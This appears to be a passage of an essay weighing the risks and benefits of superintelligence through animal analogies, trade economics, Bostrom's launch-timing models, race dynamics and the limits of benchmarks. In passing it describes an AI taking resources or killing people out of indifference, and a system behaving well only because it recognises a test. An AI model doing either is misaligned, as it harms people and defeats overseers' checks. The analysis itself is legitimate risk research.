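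These gorillas recovered because some people happened to care about them and paid for rangers and vets, after other people had killed gorillas and cleared their forests. Senckenberg expects a related group, Grauer's gorillas, to decline rapidly if conservation efforts stop. Baum and colleagues note that an alien civilisation might be as divided as ours. The same could be true of AI systems from different companies, so some of them might protect us from others. But when AI companies promise to benefit humanity, they mean something better than the situation of these gorillas, a thousand animals living on a few mountains and dependent on somebody else's funding.

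The comparison with gorillas is weakest on how the more intelligent species came to exist. Campanella (2024), writing for Project Syndicate, says that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage "by pure chance". Those ancestors were also ours, so gorillas did not design humans, inspect them or decide whether to create them. Bostrom says that our advantage is that "we get to make the first move". The gorillas' situation can therefore show us what it is like to be the less intelligent species, but not how well a species does when it designs the more intelligent one.

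The comparison also gives different results depending on the animal chosen. People look after honeybees because they make honey and pollinate crops, but ignore most species in the sea. Most of the largest mammals in Australia and the Americas died out after people arrived, although scientists dispute how much of this hunting caused. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, far more than there would be without people, but a great many of them live in crowded sheds.

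These animals fared differently because people needed some of them, competed with others for land and food, and were fond of a few. An AI that ran on electricity would compete with us for some land and energy, so we would be more like the large mammals than like fish in the deep sea. For some years it might also need people to build and repair its hardware, as we need bees, but that would protect us only until robots could do the work.

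### The short record of human intelligence

Gorillas have suffered from human intelligence. Klotz asks whether intelligence is good even for the species that has it. Without anything like general intelligence, sharks have lasted for more than 400 million years and cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the air with oxygen, for at least 2.7 billion, compared with 300,000 years for humans.

Klotz treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. About three-quarters of all species died out after an asteroid hit the Earth 66 million years ago. The survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and live in burrows or in water. Palaeontologists do not list large brains among the traits that helped, and mammals' brains grew mostly after the dinosaurs had gone. Large brains seem to help individuals, since large-brained birds die at lower rates. But mammals with larger brains are at greater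 risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

Klotz claims that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that endangers the species using it. People took about 290,000 years to invent farming, but only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. Klotz calls this the "existential risk paradox" and expects even a well-aligned AGI to have the same problem, because any mind that can change the world in powerful ways may do so before it can predict the results.

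Cyanobacteria are a counterexample because they endangered nearly all life, perhaps including themselves, without having any intelligence. The oxygen they released more than two billion years ago was probably poisonous to much of the life then alive, and may have helped freeze most of the planet. Intelligence also lets a species notice such dangers and can help it prevent them. In 2022, for example, NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. Klotz takes this kind of objection seriously, but replies that people have so far created new dangers faster than they have learned to prevent them.

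The comparison of lifespans is also uneven because sharks are a group of more than 500 species, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. A typical mammal species lasts only about a million years. It would be fairer to compare sharks with primates, which have lasted for at least 55 million years. Klotz also acknowledges that the comparison has survivorship bias, since we compare ourselves with the simple creatures that lasted and forget the many that did not.

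Klotz chose persistence as the measure because it does not favour clever species, and because an extinct species cannot achieve anything else. The second reason shows that survival is necessary for whatever else people value, but not that a longer-lived species has more of what they value.

One young species can still tell us something. Suppose that humanity had faced a 0.1% chance of extinction in every century of its existence. The chance of surviving all 3,000 centuries would have been

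0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05.

Since we did survive, the natural dangers were probably smaller than that, but our survival is very little evidence about man-made dangers. If the risk since 1945 had been as high as 50% a century, humanity would still have had a 57% chance of surviving the 81 years to 2026. The evidence is weaker still because nobody would be here to calculate the odds if humanity had died out. So Klotz is right that the long-term survival value of intelligence is unproven, but the record gives little support to the stronger suggestion that it is negative.

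Even a firm answer would only partly settle whether to build a new mind. Human intelligence has so far been useful to humans and mostly bad for gorillas, and if people died out tomorrow, that would not show that gorillas had benefited from us. Similarly, a new intelligence might last a billion years without doing us any good. Klotz's argument applies more directly to AI that people use as a tool, because such AI would increase our own power to change the world.

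### Humans in the service of ants

Gorillas have never been able to tell us what to do. Conitzer asks what would happen if a much less intelligent species could. He writes short fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants, which have somehow made humans want whatever the ants want, as ants understand it.

In one memoir, the humans build bridges for the colony and throw spears at anteaters. They never study disease, because the ants don't know it exists, so they can't help when the ants start dying in large numbers. In another, the humans have more freedom and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they set up enormous anteater farms and release the animals next to the ants in order to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

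The ants might try to prevent such surprises by allowing only actions they can recognise. The humans can then lead an infected ant away from the nest but are not allowed to use a fungicide, so many colonies collapse. If the humans are allowed only to give information, they can tell the ants where to find food but cannot explain an infection. Conitzer compares this information-only arrangement with Bengio's Scientist AI.

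More ambitious arrangements also have odd results. If the ants declare the anthill sacred, humans take over the galaxy to protect it, but no ant ever leaves Earth. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. After some controversy, it decides that they would want to travel in spaceships at close to the speed of light.

The ants can keep control by limiting the humans to things ants understand, or they can give up most of it to get the larger benefits. If we stood in the same relation to a superintelligence, we might be unable to ask for its best ideas or check them, even if it obeyed us perfectly.

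But people may never be in the position of ants. An ant cannot be taught what a fungus is, but most people can learn in an afternoon roughly what a fungicide does. We can also accept help that we do not understand if we can tell whether it worked. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still do not fully know how they work, but they know that patients sleep through operations and wake up afterwards. This kind of check would work for many of the cures in Amodei's forecast. It is less useful when harm takes decades to appear, or when people cannot tell whether a result is good.

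Conitzer considers several ways in which AI might fall short of the comparison. It might go only a little further than the most talented people, so that others could follow its reasoning with enough effort. He doubts this, noting that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum theory a century after its discovery. He finds it more realistic that AI might far exceed us in speed or engineering while understanding some things less well than we do. People could still usefully direct such a system, though it could also do terrible damage.

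Dogs show that a weaker mind can benefit without being able to give sensible instructions, provided that somebody kind makes the decisions. A dog does not understand vaccination but is better off for it. It also has no say in whether its owner has it neutered. Conitzer does not count the owner's decisions as alignment, because they follow a human idea of what is good for dogs.

### Trade with a stronger partner

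Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, has argued that the main reason people do not trade with ants is that we cannot talk to them. We can already talk to AI, so perhaps the new minds would have reasons to trade with us even if they were not especially kind. The economic principle of comparative advantage supports this hope, because two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

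Suppose that an AI and a person can each write reports or cook meals:

| | Reports in an hour | Meals in an hour | What one meal costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 reports |
| Person | 1 | 2 | Half a report |

The AI is far better than the person at both cooking and writing reports. But the AI could write two reports in the time it takes to cook a meal, while the person could write only half a report in the time they take to cook one. Both gain if the AI writes one report for the person in exchange for one meal.

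For example, the person works an eight-hour day and needs four reports. On her own, she spends four hours writing them and four hours cooking eight meals. If she cooks all day instead, she makes sixteen meals, trades four of them to the AI for four reports, and has twelve left. The AI also gains, because cooking four meals itself would take it as long as writing eight reports.

So the person can always usefully sell something, but not necessarily for much. The most that the AI's owner would pay for an hour of her cooking is four reports, which the AI can write in less than two and a half minutes. As the AI's time becomes cheaper, the price of her time falls too. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, finds a similar result for a whole economy with AGI. In his model, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero,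 though a small share of a vastly richer economy could still be a good income.

In the example so far, the person cannot end up worse off than she would be on her own, because she can always refuse to trade and eat her own cooking. This changes when both sides need something scarce, such as the land that grows her ingredients. Suppose that it takes one field to feed a person and that she rents hers. If she sells all sixteen meals' worth of cooking at one report each, she earns 16 reports a day. But if solar panels on the same field could run the AI for an extra hour every day, the field would yield 100 more reports. Leaving aside the cost of the panels and computers, the AI's owner could offer up to 100 reports a day in rent. She could not match that, because even at the best price for her cooking she would earn only 32 a day.

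She still has a comparative advantage in cooking, and the AI's owner would still gain by hiring her, but her pay no longer buys enough to eat. Charles Dillon, in *On comparative advantage and AGI*, compares this with what happened to horses, which people still keep for pleasure, but in far smaller numbers than before the motor car.

How likely this is depends on prices. If reports became so plentiful that nobody wanted more of them, the AI's owner would offer less for the field. Better technology could also make the cook more productive, or let people grow more food on less land. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* accepts that technological progress might keep wages up for a time, but predicts that progress will eventually slow while land and energy stay scarce. It calls it "highly plausible" that wages will be too low to live on in the long run.

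The outcome also depends on ownership. If the cook owned her field, the same offer would make her rich, since she could rent it out for 100 reports a day and buy food grown elsewhere. *AGI will not make labor worthless* gives a similar reason for hope: people will control the wealth that automation creates and spend it on human pursuits. Both cases benefit only people who own assets or can tax those who do.

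Governments could also limit what the machines use. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith says that comparative advantage will preserve good jobs if a constraint applies to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of computing power or a legal limit on land and energy for data centres. In the example, if a law reserved enough fields for food, the cook would have to outbid only other people.

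All of this assumes that the stronger party has to trade for what it wants. If the AI buys all sixteen meals at one report each, it gains 16 reports a day, since cooking them itself would have meant giving up 32. If it could take the field without giving anything in return, it would gain 100. A commenter under *On comparative advantage and AGI* says more bluntly that an AI could kill people and turn their atoms into computer hardware. So MIRI is right that trade protects the weaker party only when the stronger party would lose more by taking than it would gain. Courts and police, the risk of a fight, or its own reluctance to steal might deter it. Human traders usually have some such protection, but courts and police might be too weak to deter a superintelligence.

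### Why no comparison settles the matter

The cases show that great intelligence does not by itself make a creature kind or cruel to weaker ones. Humans farm chickens, protect gorillas and ignore plankton. The cases also give some support to MIRI's claim that indifference can be enough to cause serious harm, since people rarely hated the animals whose habitats they destroyed. Anyone who expects to benefit from a mind that people could not control should therefore be able to say what would protect us, such as its need for our work, its care for us, or a power that could stop it.

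But the comparisons do not tell us how likely any of these protections would be. Nobody knows whether AI would treat humans more as humans treat gorillas or as they treat dogs, and it may do neither. It is too easy to pick the animal that suits one's argument, and adding more examples does not help if they all differ from the AI case in the same way.

All these encounters differ in one way from the creation of a human-level AI, whose developers can design it, train it, and test it before putting it to work. Gorillas did not design us, Aztecs did not train the Spaniards, and the ants in Conitzer's story had no way to test their humans first. This difference could make the outcome much better than the history of other species suggests, or hardly better at all if the AI has aims that its developers failed to notice.

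## How much risk the expected benefit would justify

Testing a new intelligence before releasing it can reduce the danger but can't show that there is none, so anyone who wants the benefits has to decide how much risk to accept. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the most explicit attempt so far to work this out in advance. Bostrom objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will die before long without it.

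He takes the person-affecting view, so he counts only how long and how well people alive today will live. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

The average person alive today can expect to live for about another 40 years. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence that worked as intended would find treatments for ageing, so that everyone's yearly risk of death fell to that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching the system has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

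(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general version also allows for changes in how good life is:

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is a person's yearly risk of dying without superintelligence (1 in 40), m1 is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is before and after. When the yearly risk stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk. So a life without superintelligence is worth q0/m0, and a life after a successful launch is worth q1/m1. Launching is better when (1 − x) × q1/m1 is greater than q0/m0, and rearranging this gives the formula.

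If a successful launch adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or one third. Amodei forecasts a lifespan of about 150 years, which would give a thirty-year-old another 120 years and make the limit two thirds.

These limits are so high partly because they come from comparing an immediate launch with never launching. Developers can also wait and make the system safer.

### When waiting makes the launch safer

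Suppose that safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, p, at a steady rate, r. Each year of delay then has a cost and a benefit. People have a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, but they lose a long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is m0 × (1 − p). The benefit is the fall in the risk, r × p. If the long life is valuable enough to outweigh everything else, people should wait while the benefit exceeds the cost, and launch once p has fallen to

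m0 / (m0 + r).

A risk that falls by 10% a year has an r of about 0.105, which gives a limit of 19%. Bostrom's full formula also counts the years people live before the launch, but this hardly changes the result. If the risk today is p0, it reaches the limit after (1/r) × ln(p0/limit) years.

For example, suppose that launching today would carry a 50% risk. An immediate launch gives people 700 more years on average. If they wait a little over nine years, the risk falls to 19% and the average rises to about 910 years, even though a fifth of the people alive today would die before the launch. Bostrom's formula gives these waits for other starting points:

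| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow safety research both favour an early launch. Fast research soon removes most of the risk, while slow research leaves people dying as they wait for small improvements. If the risk today is 95%, in line with MIRI's estimate, and slow research cuts it by 1% a year, the formula gives a wait of 31 years, followed by a launch with a 69% chance of killing everyone.

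### Why a bigger benefit soon stops mattering

The size of the benefit affects the two decisions very differently:

| Average years left after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Highest risk at which launching now beats waiting, if the risk falls 10% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 33% | 6% |
| 120 | 67% | 13% |
| 400 | 90% | 17% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 18.6% |
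| 14,000 | 99.7% | 19.1% |
| No upper limit | 100% | 19.2% |

In the last column, raising the benefit from 1,400 years to 14,000 makes almost no difference. People would gain the same long life from an early launch as from a late one, so the choice of when to launch depends on the chance of gaining it. Even an infinite benefit would not justify launching today at a 25% risk if the risk were falling by 10% a year.

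The speed of safety research matters much more. For a very large benefit, the limit is 71% if the risk falls by 1% a year but only 3.5% if it falls by 50% a year. In the example with a 50% risk today, if safety research cut the risk by 50% a year instead of 10%, the average would rise from 910 years to about 1,230.

Once people accept that superintelligence could greatly extend their lives, further evidence of how good it would be adds little to the case for building it quickly. Evidence that the benefit was small would still matter, as the first rows of the table show. Otherwise, the case depends on how large the risk is and how fast it is falling.

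### Impatience, caution and tests

Bostrom's basic model counts a year of life in the year 3000 as much as one now, but many people care less about the distant future. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, 1,400 years are equivalent to 33, and 40 years to 18. Launching now is then better than never launching only if the risk is below 44%, instead of 97%. The best wait in the example increases from about nine years to eleven.

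Impatience can also favour an earlier launch. If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, impatient people want it to start soon, and the same 3% discount shortens the wait to under seven years.

People may also value extra years less once they already expect many. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom borrows a middle estimate from health economics, in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Doubling someone's remaining years then multiplies the value by 1.67, so they would accept a risk of death of up to 40% and refuse the coin flip. A life of 1,400 years is worth 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times, and the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls only to 93%. But the estimate comes from research on ordinary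 lifespans, and applying it to someone's thousandth year is a guess.

Safety research may also speed up once the real system exists, because researchers can examine it and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and much slower progress later. In these versions of the model, the best plan often includes a pause of some months or a few years between building the system and releasing it widely. Under this approach, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", it can even make sense to build the system sooner to reach this productive stage.

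Tests can make the pause more useful. Bostrom imagines developers who think their system is equally likely to have a 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99% chance of causing catastrophe, which gives an average estimate of 50%. He assumes that a system's chance of failing a test equals its actual risk. Without any safety work in the meantime, one pass lowers the average estimate to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. Developers should therefore choose a rule for responding to results instead of fixing a launch date in advance.

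But a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass such a test four times out of five. The tests help only if their results can change the decision, and they would be less informative than Bostrom assumes if the system behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

### Why economists reach much lower limits

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate how much risk a planner acting for humanity would accept in return for greater wealth. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and by 30% a year with a well-behaved AI in charge. If the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 0.28%.

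Growiec and Prettner, like Bostrom, set the highest acceptable risk at one minus the ratio of the value of declining to the value of success. Bostrom's limit is high because he values declining at 40 years and success at 1,400. Growiec and Prettner's planner would already have 99.7% of the greatest possible value without AI, so success would add very little and the limit is low.

This follows from an assumption about how quickly people tire of wealth, which they measure with a number, θ. Let C be consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence. If θ is 1, the value of consumption is ln C, so every doubling adds the same amount, however rich people already are. On that assumption, the acceptable risk rises to about 45%. Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, for which the value is

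2 × (1 − 1/√C).

This can never reach 2. At 100 times subsistence it is already 1.8, so unlimited wealth would add only 0.2. Someone in that position should refuse any gamble with more than a 10% chance of death, whatever the prize.

The 0.28% figure also depends on how rich people are to begin with. The published limits are consistent with a starting level of about 47,000 times subsistence, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. If people started at 100 times subsistence, the same assumptions would allow a risk of about 6%, which is about twenty times as high but still far below Bostrom's limits.

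In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The risk the planner would accept depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and it is far higher if the AI also reduces deaths from disease. In earlier work, Jones and Robert Hall explained that richer societies spend a larger share of their income on health because an extra purchase means less to a rich person, while an extra year of life remains valuable. So people who are already comfortable have good reason to refuse a gamble for more goods, but might accept one for a much longer life.

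That explains much of the gap between the two results. Bostrom counts extra years and puts no limit on their value, while Growiec and Prettner count extra consumption and put a low limit on its value. The models also make different assumptions about a world without AI. Everyone alive today still dies in Bostrom's model, but humanity continues indefinitely in Growiec and Prettner's, so extinction destroys all of that future.

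Both approaches support spending more on safety. Growiec and Prettner calculate that even with θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. That figure is hard to take literally, but even a far smaller one would greatly exceed what the world now spends on safety.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's argument depends heavily on the person-affecting view. On the impersonal view, a delay is bad mainly because something else, such as a nuclear war, might destroy civilisation first.

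Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 0.1% a year. Replacing m0 with 0.001 in the formula for waiting lowers the limit from 19% to 0.9%. If the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows from nine years to 38. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

A small concern for later generations also makes a large difference to the risk. If people in the same example gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations, they could wait nearly 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 19%. But people who are old today would sacrifice more, because more of them would die before the launch.

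The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people (the person-affecting view) a "deniability clause". He worries that politicians will take the results as advice, and that Bostrom can then say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does write that his models do not by themselves support any policy, and he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a better view, as a party is one part of a parliament.

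Studying one consideration at a time is reasonable, and governments do generally care more about living citizens than about people in the distant future. But Häggström's criticism of the presentation is fair. The surgery comparison is memorable and sounds like a verdict on whether to build superintelligence, and readers can easily forget that the analysis considers only existing people.

A related objection is that the models leave out much of what existing people want. Besides wanting to live longer themselves, many people hope that their children will outlive them and that humanity will continue. Bostrom replies that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake while younger people might want to hurry for their parents' sake. This is plausible for relatives who are alive now, but it does not cover a living person's wish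 that there still be people in a thousand years.

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, then, a 97% chance that everyone dies is just as bad as the certain death of 97% of people. But in the second case the survivors could have children and rebuild, and even then almost everyone would think it monstrous to launch. Bostrom answers that he gave the 97% figure only to show when life expectancy rises, not as an acceptable level of risk. His later models add caution and other refinements but still give extinction no weight beyond the deaths of existing people.

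### Whether the benefit is real, and who agreed to the gamble

Bostrom assumes the 1,400 years and gives only a brief case for expecting them. As of October 2026, AI had not produced a fully approved drug, let alone a cure for ageing. If a launch that killed nobody had only a 10% chance of giving people those 1,400 years, and otherwise changed nothing, the average person would have 176 years left afterwards. The highest risk of death that would justify launching now rather than never would then fall from 97% to 77%. With a 1% chance, it would be 25%.

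The calculation is the same if the treatments work but reach only one person in ten. The average is still 176 years, but nine people in ten would face the risk of death for no gain.

The models also treat every failure as death. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, which would raise the tolerable chance of misalignment. But the survivors might live in conditions worse than death, which would lower it.

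People would lose less by waiting if ordinary medicine, or the specialised AI tools that Aguirre favours, doubled their remaining years from 40 to 80. In the example with a 50% risk today, the limit would fall from 19% to 10% and the best wait would grow from nine years to fifteen. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify much longer delays. But he treats such a breakthrough as a variation on his model and does not estimate how likely it is, although that likelihood matters a great deal to someone who is 40.

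A surgeon also needs the patient's consent, however good the odds, and Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would go too far, because it would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that a majority would agree. He expects that an average person, if asked what risk of death in 2030 they would take for a life of a thousand years, would find the question absurd.

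Bostrom's calculation shows at most that the gamble could be good for the average person, and that would not give a developer the right to take it on behalf of people who have not consented. We would not let a company put an experimental medicine in the water supply, even if the company expected the medicine to save more people than it killed. People who die during a delay did not consent to the delay either, but most people distinguish between withholding a possible cure and imposing a deadly risk.

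In a vote, a majority could still impose the risk on everyone who voted against it, and voters cannot give fully informed consent to outcomes that nobody has thought of. A vote would still be better than the procedure that Growiec and Prettner expect, in which a few political leaders or heads of AI companies decide. They suspect that such people are unusually willing to accept existential risk.

### Who gains from haste and who from delay

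The average also hides large differences between people. Using Bostrom's formula with a 50% risk today that falls by 10% a year, and 1,400 years after a successful launch, people with different prospects would choose very differently:

| Person | Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk at which they would launch now | Best wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone who is seriously ill | 2 | 82% | None |
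| An eighty-year-old | 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| The average person | 40 | 19% | 9 years |
| A twenty-year-old | 60 | 13% | 13 years |

Thirteen years is probably too short a wait for the twenty-year-old. The formula spreads her risk of death evenly over her life, but she is unlikely to die before middle age. If she is healthy and lives in a rich country, she already has the 0.07% yearly risk that superintelligence is supposed to give everyone. She could wait decades for a safer launch and lose very little, whereas the person with two years to live would probably die before it happened.

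Bostrom argues that people who are poor or unhappy should also tend to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favour launching earlier. This argument assumes that the benefits would reach them, which poverty could prevent.

Bostrom thinks a healthy eighty-year-old could have as much to live for as anyone. In his view, people who say policy should protect the young because an eighty-year-old has already had a full life are confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would have given up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

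He also points out that if the people deciding are always healthy and fairly young, they may always choose to wait. By the time they are old, others will have replaced them and will have their own reasons to delay.

### Rivals who would all prefer to wait

All of this assumes that one careful decision-maker can choose the launch date. Bostrom admits that nobody has such control, and warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful countries or military projects, or become a permanent ban. He is more comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions. But he puts any current lead at a few months, much shorter than many of the waits in his tables.

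Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how competition could lead to a launch that nobody wants. Two rivals each have a system that is safe with probability π. Whoever launches first pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, wins a prize V. If it is unsafe, both rivals suffer a loss D. When the winner takes everything, their expected results are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

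follower: −(1 − π)D

Suppose that π is 80%, V is 100, D is 1,000 and I is 10. The leader's expected loss is 130 and the follower's is 200. If nobody launched, neither would lose anything. But a developer that is sure its rival is about to launch would rather lose 130 than 200, so it launches first.

The shared loss is the same for leader and follower, so it does not affect which position a rival prefers. Each rival prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I, which here means whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5. But the leader expects to gain from a launch only if the prize exceeds 262.5, and the two rivals together expect to gain only if it exceeds 512.5. Tan calls the range in which rivals launch despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". Doubling the size of the catastrophe widens this range, because it raises the prize needed to justify a launch without weakening the incentive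 to be first.

Good intentions can make the race worse. If a developer believes that its own system is 80% safe and its rival's only 70% safe, going first is worth an extra tenth of D to it. In the example, that is 100, more than the expected value of the prize itself. The developers who fear catastrophe most then have the strongest reason to hurry, and each may be wrong that its own system is the safest.

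Tan's result depends on the assumption that somebody will launch. If a developer trusted its rival to hold back, it would compare losing 130 with losing nothing, and the size of the catastrophe would deter it. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, rivals can keep to an agreement to be careful when the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

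Which model fits better probably depends on whether rivals can see what the others are doing. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 show that some restraint is possible during a race, although a company can delay for a few weeks without losing its place.

Tan considers two ways of changing the incentives. A regulator could require the leader to deposit money before launching, and keep the deposit if the leader launched without an independent safety certificate. To make the leader take full account of the harm to both sides, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which nobody could pay if the catastrophe was extinction. Smaller deposits would still discourage some launches. Alternatively, a treaty could guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example, the share would have to be about 49%. Rival governments seem unlikely to agree to that, but a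 smaller share would still weaken the reason to rush.

Inspections would help early on by assuring each side that the other was not close to launching. But near the end, a developer who learned from them that its rival was about to finish might release its own unfinished system first. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's advice to move quickly and then pause, because the pause would come when the pressure to launch was greatest. If developers hurried to that point and then could not stop, people would bear the extra risk of haste without the safety work that was supposed to justify it.

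## What tests and forecasts can show before release

Real tests are less informative than the ones in Bostrom's model. Developers can measure a new system's abilities fairly well, but they can measure its usefulness less well than most people assume. They have weak evidence about its aims and hardly any evidence about what will happen to a society in which millions of people depend on it.

### How a benchmark works and how soon it expires

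A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Testers give the same tasks to every model, and often to some people, and compare the results. Benchmarks are inexpensive and easy to repeat. But the score only measures how well a model does those tasks, and people usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model can reason.

A test score can quickly go out of date. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. People could solve all of them within a limited number of actions, while leading models then scored under 1%. As far as its designers knew, AI had nearly mastered every other benchmark of its kind.

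Six months later, OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 99.9%. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, according to results from ARC Prize, the benchmark's organiser, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Both scores came from setups adapted for OpenAI's systems; on the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. The adapted score may be a better guide to what customers get if the product, like the adapted setup, keeps its reasoning from one step to the next. The standard score is fairer for comparing companies. MindStudio, a software vendor, complains that OpenAI's launch chart set Astra's adapted score beside older models' scores from less favourable conditions.

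A low test score shows what current models cannot do, but not how long that limit will last. Anyone who concluded in March that AI could not cope with unfamiliar problems was wrong by the autumn.

High scores can mislead too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes how developers may train a model to do well on a particular test, or how the questions may leak into its training data. When researchers removed an answer option from questions in MMLU, a well-known test of academic knowledge, GPT-4 could guess the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen some of the questions. OpenAI also paid for a mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not learn this until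 the day OpenAI announced a new model's score.

A test's answer key is sometimes wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close check of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. In 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A physicist who answered every question correctly would therefore score about 84%, and a model that scored 95% would have to match some of the wrong answers.

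Even a correct answer may not be good work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked the maintainers of software projects to review AI-written code that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

### A model's best and its usual performance

Most benchmarks measure whether a model can do a task, not whether it does so every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models repeatedly on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four similar questions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and similar questions.

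The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Most of the mistakes (73%) were in visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did with text.

Small failure rates matter more in long tasks. Suppose that the medicine designer gets each step of its work right 97% of the time, and that a project takes 30 steps, any of which can ruin it. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chance of finishing correctly is

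0.97^30 ≈ 0.40.

At 99.9% a step, it would be 97%. A benchmark on which both systems scored "nearly perfect" would hide most of this difference.

In mathematics, only a model's best attempt matters, because a computer can discard the failed proofs. But a patient usually gets one diagnosis, so a system could easily become good enough to prove famous theorems before it was reliable enough to run a clinic.

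### Whether the tool helps the people who use it

A capable AI system is not necessarily a useful one. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

The best way to measure a tool's usefulness is to choose at random who uses it and who goes without. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial like this for METR, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task,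 whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers completed 246 tasks in all.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on the time taken |
| --- | --- |
| 34 economists, predicting the result | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, predicting the result | 38% less |
| The programmers, before doing the tasks | 24% less |
| The programmers, after finishing the study | 20% less |
| Measurement | 19% more |

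An hour's work without AI thus took about 71 minutes with it, and the programmers believed it had taken 48.

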